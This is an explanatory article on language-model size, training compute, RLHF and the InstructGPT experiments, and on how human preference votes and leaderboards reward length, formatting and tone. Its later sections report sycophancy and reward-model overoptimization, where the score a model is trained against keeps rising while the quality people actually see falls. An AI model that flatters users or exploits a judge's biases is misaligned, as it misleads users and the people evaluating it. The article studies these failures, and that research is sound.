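# Model size, alignment and usefulness in deployed language models

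## What do size, training and usefulness mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it, one small piece at a time. Companies sell access to these models as chat assistants and coding tools, and through programming interfaces (APIs) on which other firms build products. The models vary widely in size, and for some years developers treated increasing size as the main way to improve them. But in January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reported that human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

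### Parameters, tokens and computation

A language model's size ordinarily means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model answers requests. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes as chunks that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

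*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives two rules of thumb for estimating computation from a model's parameter count. Serving a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about 4N more operations per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

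GPT-3, for example, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so dividing the total by 6 × 175 billion gives about 300 billion training tokens. Running GPT-3 takes about 350 billion operations per token, compared with 2.6 billion for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

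A model is trained once, but serving it takes compute on every request. By these rules, total serving compute exceeds training compute once the model has served more than three times as many tokens as it trained on. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the two for a model with 13 billion parameters, 577 billion training tokens and a trillion tokens served. The total is 7.1 × 10²² operations, more than a third of them from serving.

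The rules leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the text before it. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because they worked mostly with passages of 1,024 tokens, but some current models accept a million, and at that length the omission matters. *AI scaling*, a running overview of the field by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the wait for a first token grew with the square of the input length for two GPT-5.6 models and almost in proportion to it for two Claude 5 models. Two models of equal size can therefore need quite different amounts of computation to process a long document.

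### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter on every token. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes this design, which replaces one block in each layer with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small network scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The size of such a model can mean either its total number of parameters or the number of active parameters, which are those it uses on a given token.

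The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes both total and active parameter counts for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each layer of V4-Flash has 256 selectable experts and runs six of them for each token, plus one that always runs. The model has 284 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active for each token. The larger V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active.

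The training rule assumes that every parameter is used to process every token, as *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) points out, so for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N has to be the active count. The table applies the rules to GPT-3, the two DeepSeek models and Olmo 3, a dense model whose whole training process is documented in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The parameter counts come from the developers, and the operation counts are approximate.

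| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Training operations | Operations per served token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 350 billion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 64 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 98 billion |

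V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs little more than a quarter of the operations per token. V4-Flash is nine times the size of Olmo 3 32B but takes less than half the computation to run. All the inactive parameters still have to be held in memory, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes, so the total count still determines how much hardware a developer needs before it can serve anyone. The total and a single active count may not be enough to describe a model's size. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released in September, has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it reads input and 16 billion when it writes output.

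Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, since the developer releases them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly do not disclose the sizes of their leading commercial models. A comparison that includes those models has to use outside estimates or price, which also reflects profit margins, hardware and competition.

### Why developers expected larger models to be better

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the pretraining loss of each, that is, how badly it predicted text it had not seen. Where neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

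L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c about 8.8 × 10¹³.

Doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by 0.95, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 0.70. Each doubling brings a modest gain, but the curve was smooth over many orders of magnitude and showed no sign of flattening at the largest sizes. A developer could therefore predict how much a larger model would reduce the loss before paying to train it. The paper recommended using most of any additional computing budget to train larger models, with comparatively little going to extra data.

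Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that last piece of advice in 2022. They found that about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, as *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) recounts. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170, far more than Hoffmann's optimum, which doesn't account for the compute needed to serve the model.

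Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to quality when models come from different years. *DeepSeek-V4* reports the company's own tests of models that had only been pretrained, in which V4-Flash beat the older V3.2 on most benchmarks with less than half the total parameters. Size still mattered between models of the same generation trained in largely the same way, but how much depended on the task. The larger V4-Pro scored 55.2 to V4-Flash's 30.1 on a test of factual recall (SimpleQA Verified), but only 87.5 to 86.9 on a set of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

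### From base model to product

A low pretraining loss does not make a model do what a user asks. Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI. If someone types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", GPT-3 might well add the same request about climate change, then another about the big bang, without answering any of them. Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, the version trained on human feedback, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

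Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to whichever token came next in the source text, whatever that text was, but a user wants text that does a job. Ouyang and colleagues call the prediction objective "misaligned" for this reason. Adding parameters makes a model better at prediction, which is the wrong objective. A flawless predictor of web text would still continue a list whenever that was the most likely continuation, even if the user wanted something else.

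Developers close the gap with further training. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives the standard sequence:

1. Pretraining on a huge general collection of text produces a base model, fluent and broadly knowledgeable but adapted to no particular task.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of good answers to typical requests.
3. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, in which case the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

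Post-training is everything after the base model, and real pipelines have more steps than these. Ettinger and colleagues followed Olmo 3's main pretraining run with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, focused on mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. Between SFT and reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combines them by distillation, training a single model to match what the specialists would have produced.

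In 2022 OpenAI suggested that post-training mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, because the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. *Controllable AI* still describes SFT that way. The description fits current pipelines as a whole less well, because Ettinger and colleagues saw gains from every post-training stage of the reasoning version of Olmo 3. They had also deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, so a recent base model may handle the moon-landing request better than GPT-3 did. The difference between base models and post-trained ones was probably greatest around 2022.

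### Capability, alignment and usefulness

Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it well. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, it returned four multiple-choice options without picking one. GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time, so it had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Researchers often draw out such abilities with few-shot prompting, which means placing a few worked examples before the request. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) bases a standard for helpfulness on this technique, suggesting one might hope that a truly helpful model would do as well without examples as an unaligned model does with them.

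Alignment concerns whether a model does what people want of it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define an aligned system as helpful, honest and harmless, a phrase later work adopted. They produced much of this behaviour in base models by putting 4,600 words of invented conversations before each request. This changed how the model behaved without changing its parameters, so its knowledge and skill stayed the same. They also note that even a perfectly aligned agent can fail because it has a mistaken belief or cannot carry out what it intends. A small model, for example, may attempt exactly what the user wanted and get it wrong.

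A model is useful if it makes the user's task go better at an acceptable price and speed, so usefulness depends on response time as well as capability and alignment. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the computation this uses is known as test-time compute. Ettinger and colleagues built one version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length and another that skips the reasoning, because they judged that everyday chat gains more from a quick reply. Test-time compute also lets a smaller model partly close the gap with a larger one. By the serving rule, V4-Flash can write nearly four tokens with the computation V4-Pro uses for one. With a larger reasoning budget, V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but it remains behind on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks.

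Evidence about usefulness comes in several forms:

- Paired preferences: raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the preference rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Ouyang and colleagues made this their main metric, though their raters were not the customers who had written the prompts.
- Task time and quality: researchers give people realistic work to do with one model, with another or with none, then time them and grade the results. This is the closest match to the definition, and it is slow and expensive.
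- Benchmarks: fixed sets of questions, usually with answers that a program can check. They are cheap to repeat but may not resemble real use. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for in the InstructGPT data, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and Kahn concluded that academic benchmarks might be a poor proxy for what businesses want.
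- Purchases: buyers weigh quality against price and speed for themselves, with their own money, but only among the models on sale. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash until a new Pro model arrived, and from that date its traffic could no longer show whether anyone would have paid extra for V4-Pro.

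## Can a small model trained on human feedback beat one a hundred times larger?

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, paid labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, trained on human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But GPT-3 had only been pretrained, so the two models differed in training as well as size. What the result shows about size depends on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers from GPT-3, and on which prompts and judges they used.

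### The forerunner: summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI had seen a similar pattern two years earlier on a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started with models trained on the posters' own summaries. Labellers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers used these choices to train the models further with reinforcement learning.

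Labellers compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on human-written summaries. Size still helped among models trained on feedback, as a 6.7-billion-parameter version did significantly better than the 1.3-billion one.

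Some of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five points, leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models.

In one respect this test was fairer than the InstructGPT comparison, because the larger model had been trained for the task. But labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the researchers could not afford to have them write a matching set of high-quality summaries for the supervised models. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra human effort, regardless of its form.

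Researchers outside OpenAI have found the same pattern. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the procedure with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Quality rose with size, and their two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so their results support the trend more than the human preference rates.

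### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to the tasks OpenAI's customers asked for. They trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with GPT-3's architecture. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, provided the human judgements. Most prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier instruction-following model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested the models only on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data.

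The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote good answers to 12,725 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. Labellers also wrote 11,295 of the prompts themselves, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The researchers trained the models for 16 passes over this data. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting human-written answers they had not seen, but labellers rated the models' own answers higher with further training.

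For the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs at once, so one prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers used them to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its loss is

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ].

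Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, and y_l is the other answer. The reward model, with parameters θ, produces the scores r_θ(x, y_w) and r_θ(x, y_l). C(K,2) is the number of pairs, and E is the average over the data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the scores into the model's estimate of the probability that the labeller would choose y_w.

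If both answers get the same score, the estimate is 50% and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the estimate is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. Only differences between scores matter, so the researchers shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

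The pairs of answers to one prompt overlap heavily because each answer appears in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

OpenAI used a single reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to train InstructGPT models of all three sizes. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and running it would have needed far more compute. Sharing one reward model also makes the three sizes easier to compare. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter model therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size. A developer needs that reward model for training, although customers never pay to run it.

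The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human answers attached. The reward model supplied the scores, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the parameters. The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ].

π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters φ, gives to answer y. π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it. The first average runs over customer prompts and the model's own answers, the second over text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

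The term with β penalizes the model for drifting from the supervised model. The logarithm, averaged over answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If the model becomes twice as likely as the supervised model to produce each token of a 200-token answer, the logarithm of the ratio is 200 × 0.69, or about 139, and the penalty is about 2.8. To offset that penalty, the new answer has to score about 2.8 higher on the reward model's scale, which corresponds to an estimated 94% chance of being preferred to the old one.

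The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with penalties of different strengths. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the predicted scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model tended to favour the summaries that people liked least. In the InstructGPT work, labellers gave poor ratings both to a model trained without a penalty and to one with β = 2. The best values of β were around 0.01 to 0.02.

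The last term, with γ set to 27.8, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. It was meant to limit drops in performance on academic benchmarks, and it made little difference to labellers' preferences. InstructGPT normally refers to the version trained with this term.

### What the labellers preferred

A small model might win because an answer with invented details easily beats one that ignores the request. One prompt contained a recipe for stuffed courgettes and asked for a shopping list. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead gave the next step of the recipe, with an oven temperature and a baking time. InstructGPT of the same size also began with a baking instruction, but then listed the ingredients with quantities, including a pound of beef, although the recipe gave no amount for beef.

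Labellers ranked plain GPT-3 last. It did better with a few-shot prompt, better again after supervised fine-tuning, and best after reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of direct comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4%. These two results are the paper's clearest evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because the models have the same size, architecture and pretraining.

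The better-known claim, that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, rests on an indirect comparison. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often each model's answers beat those of a common opponent, a supervised fine-tuned version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which they chose because its performance fell near the middle of the range. The small InstructGPT won more often against this baseline than the large GPT-3 did, whether or not GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report no head-to-head percentage between the two, so the 85% figure does not apply to that pair.

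Labellers also recorded specific faults. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers to closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a given text, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. The figure for GPT-3 was 41%. Ouyang and colleagues averaged these rates over the three model sizes, as the peer-reviewed version of the paper shows, so the rate for the 1.3-billion-parameter model alone can't be worked out from them. InstructGPT also obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did.

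The researchers tested whether any instruction training could have produced these gains. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast academic tasks such as classification and question answering as written instructions. Each run used about a million examples, compared with the 13,000 demonstrations used to train InstructGPT. The models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt and worse than the supervised baseline. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred the 175-billion InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time.

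The amount of instruction data therefore mattered less than how closely it resembled what customers asked for. That helps to explain InstructGPT's success, but its training and test prompts came from the same source, so its advantage might be smaller among users with other needs.

### From preference rates to odds

Odds are easier to compare than preference rates, because rates cannot exceed 100%. A preference rate p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 85% is 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 to 1, and 71% is 0.71/0.29, or 2.4 to 1.

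If each model has a single quality score, and the difference between two models' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other, then odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The reward model's loss is based on the same assumption about answers. If InstructGPT beats plain GPT-3 at 5.7 to 1 and prompted GPT-3 at 2.4 to 1, prompted GPT-3 should beat plain GPT-3 at 5.7/2.4, or about 2.3 to 1, which is a preference rate of about 70%.

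In log-odds, InstructGPT's lead is 1.73 over plain GPT-3 and 0.90 over prompted GPT-3. The prompt removes 0.84 of the 1.73, so on this assumption a good prompt alone closes about half the gap. This estimate is rough, and at the extremes of both error margins the share could be anywhere from a little over a quarter to just under two thirds. Even so, GPT-3 could already produce a large part of what labellers rewarded in InstructGPT, without any change to its parameters.

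The comparisons with FLAN and T0 make it possible to check the assumption, since the paper gives both direct and indirect figures for them.

| Opponent of 175B InstructGPT | Opponent's win rate against the baseline | InstructGPT's win rate against the baseline | Implied preference for InstructGPT | Observed preference for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% | 73.4% | 87% | 78% |
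| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 26.8% | 73.4% | 88% | 79% |

InstructGPT's odds against the baseline are 2.76 to 1, and the FLAN model's are 0.42 to 1. Together these imply that labellers would prefer InstructGPT to FLAN by 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time. When labellers saw the two side by side, they preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time, or 3.5 to 1. In log-odds, the observed lead was about two thirds of the implied one for both opponents. The models probably have different strengths on different kinds of prompt, which a single score cannot capture.

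Chained comparisons got the winner right in both cases but exaggerated the margin. The headline claim depends only on which model wins, so it is fairly safe, but a precise margin calculated from the baseline figures would be less reliable. The same caution applies to the summarisation result. Win rates of 61% for the small feedback model and 43% for the supervised one, both against human-written summaries, would imply that the feedback model beats the supervised one about 67% of the time.

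### Did GPT-3 get a fair chance?

The few-shot prompt was the researchers' main effort to improve GPT-3's answers, and it was modest. Two of them competed, each spending an hour with GPT-3 to find their two best pieces of text to put before a request. The winning text was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. It had to work for everything from rap lyrics to tables of lecture rooms, whereas a customer building a product might spend days on a prompt for one task.

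The wording of the test prompts may also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model, so they tended to be plain instructions, which suit a model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. One example in the paper asks for baby names by giving a heading, the names Alfred and Theo, and then the number three. A model that merely continues the text will answer that correctly. Labellers' preferences did not change significantly on such prompts, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This answers the objection about wording well, but it doesn't show what would happen on other kinds of task, because both sets of prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

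Later work on open models gives a better idea of how far prompting can go. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing three example answers in a helpful style. With this prompt, Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, scored 4.63 on the paper's own test, while the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 4.44. The paper concluded that fine-tuning may matter less than people had believed when the base model is strong.

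In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on more models and on an established test, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a request and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompted base models were fairly competitive on the first answer but usually scored lower than their tuned counterparts, and they did much worse on the follow-up. The results also allow a smaller version of OpenAI's comparison, between a tuned model and a prompted base model nine or ten times its size. The developer, Meta, has published the parameter counts.

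| Model | First answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B, instruction-tuned | 7.14 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2, 70B, base with URIAL prompt | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Llama 3, 8B, instruction-tuned | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3, 70B, base with URIAL prompt | 7.71 | 5.09 |

In the Llama 2 family, the large base model won on both answers. In the Llama 3 family, the small tuned model won, and it also beat the base version of GPT-4 with the same prompt (7.96 and 5.04). So a small tuned model can sometimes beat a much larger, carefully prompted base model, depending on how good the tuning is. Grades from GPT-4 are weaker evidence than the choices of human labellers.

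The follow-up scores are low partly because all three examples in the prompt end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the follow-up score of the base Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

They also found that the settings for choosing each token matter a great deal to a base model. A newer version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples when the software always chose the most probable token and discouraged repetition. Adding the URIAL prompt raised this only to 7.00. The tuned version did well under every setting they tried. OpenAI's researchers had noticed something similar. When they produced the examples for the InstructGPT paper, they sampled less randomly from GPT-3 than from InstructGPT because GPT-3 wrote poorly otherwise. Fine-tuning is therefore useful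 even where an expert could get similar answers from the base model, because it gives customers a model that works without an expert's help.

### Whose preferences did the experiment measure?

Most of the people who judged the answers were among the 40 contractors whose demonstrations and rankings were used to train InstructGPT, so they could be expected to prefer its answers. To test whether other people shared this preference, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of labellers who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

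The researchers also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested these on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time, so little of what they had learned was specific to individual labellers. Two labellers looking at the same pair of outputs agreed about 73% of the time.

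These checks address the worry that the model overfitted to particular people, but they do less to address the broader worry about whose preferences it learned. The new labellers came from the same two agencies, and OpenAI told labellers what counted as a good answer. Among the 19 labellers who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). Over 96% of the training data was in English. To keep costs down, only one person judged most of the comparisons, so the data doesn't show where people would disagree.

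None of the labellers had written the prompts they were judging. A labeller who reads a request for "a list of topics related to" interior design has to guess what the customer wanted, and cannot know whether the answer helped. The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees and so leaned towards people in those employees' networks. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a fluent, responsive style matters a lot and a gap in knowledge may never show.

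OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore won by a stricter standard than the one used in its training.

The labellers' preferences also affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that it hedges because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories, probably because few training prompts contained a false assumption.

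### What the small model still lacked

On prompts written by OpenAI's customers, labellers following OpenAI's instructions preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a pretrained-only GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, even when GPT-3 was given a general-purpose few-shot prompt. This showed that training on human feedback could matter more to such labellers than a hundredfold increase in size. The comparison did not test the small model against a large one with the same training, and the training did not make the small model as capable as the large one.

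In the paper's own benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trailed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all eight tests of question answering, common-sense reasoning, classification and translation, with or without examples in the prompt. Without examples, it picked the sensible continuation of a short passage 55% of the time, against 78% for GPT-3 (HellaSwag). On questions that require arithmetic or comparison within a passage, it scored 14.7, against 27.5 for GPT-3 (DROP). It did better only on summarisation. Someone who needed a correct translation and was willing to write a suitable prompt would have done better with the larger model.

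Feedback training made the larger models more truthful, but not the smallest one. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, human raters scored the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT slightly below a GPT-3 model of the same size. Labellers could therefore prefer the small model overall even though its training had not made it more accurate on such questions.

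The models that OpenAI sold under the InstructGPT name in early 2022 provide no separate test of the paper's method. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement said they were trained on the same feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and the comments below it, OpenAI later described this method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It involved no reinforcement learning, although some of the top-rated answers may have come from models trained that way. Of the models the discussion covers, only the later text-davinci-003 used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Customers' approval of the earlier versions therefore showed that training on selected good answers worked, but it is little evidence of what reinforcement learning added.

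## Does being preferred by raters mean being more useful?

Most claims that one model is better for users than another rest on preference rates, and raters usually choose an answer without checking whether it works. OpenAI's labellers judged InstructGPT this way, and visitors to public leaderboards now do the same on a much larger scale. On the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now just Arena), anyone can enter a prompt and vote between answers from two unnamed models. These votes measure usefulness well if people choose the answer that would serve them better. They often do, but they also respond to length, layout and tone, so training on their choices also pushes a model towards the style they prefer.

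### What raters reward besides substance

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, which sometimes offers users a second model's answer beside the first during ordinary conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also favoured richer formatting, which hurt OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because they often returned plain text. Users favoured answers that took longer to load too, and Scale AI suspects that people take a wait as a sign of careful work.

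Tone also affects which answers raters prefer. Arena had a language model label the tone of answers on its site and then compared their win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers, which the labelling instructions described as calm, factual and objective, lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

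Raters can penalize factual errors less than poor presentation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters answers with deliberate flaws, and those with factual errors scored better than those that were too short or had bad grammar. A reader who doesn't know the facts can still notice bad grammar, but can't tell a confident false statement from a true one.

Raters may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or endorse whatever they say. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

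### How leaderboards correct for style

Leaderboards usually give each model a single strength, β, and assume that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B),

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in InstructGPT's reward model. Software finds the strengths that best fit the votes and ranks the models by them. In August 2024 the researchers who ran Chatbot Arena added a correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

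P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ holds the weight of each difference. The researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count as 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. After they put the features on a common scale, length had a weight of 0.249 and no other feature had a weight above 0.031.

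Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose model A beats model B in 54% of votes, a lead of 0.16 in log-odds, and A's answers are typically longer by one unit on the common scale. If that extra length adds 0.25 to A's log-odds, removing its effect leaves A at −0.09. With answers of equal length, A would be expected to win only 48% of votes, which puts B ahead.

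The real rankings changed by more than that. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | All prompts: raw votes | All prompts: style-controlled | Hard prompts: raw votes | Hard prompts: style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

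GPT-4o mini ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus on raw votes and one place below it after the correction. The two models in the table that fell, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, appear from their names to be small versions in their families, though their developers have not disclosed their sizes. Llama 3.1, with a published 405 billion parameters, held its place or gained one. Raw votes can therefore make a small model with a polished style look closer to the largest models than it is. Scale AI's corrections, which also cover loading time, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

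Style control can take away credit that a model deserves, because a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate. LMSYS acknowledges this and says it hopes to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

The correction also adjusts only for features that someone has measured. When Arena later added tone and emojis to the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customised that version of Maverick "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the leaderboard. Such adjustments cannot correct for false statements that voters fail to notice.

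### What happens when training pushes a preference score too far

Training on preferences makes these biases more serious, because the model's answers shift towards whatever the judge rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. Then they optimised language models against the imitations and measured how the true reward changed.

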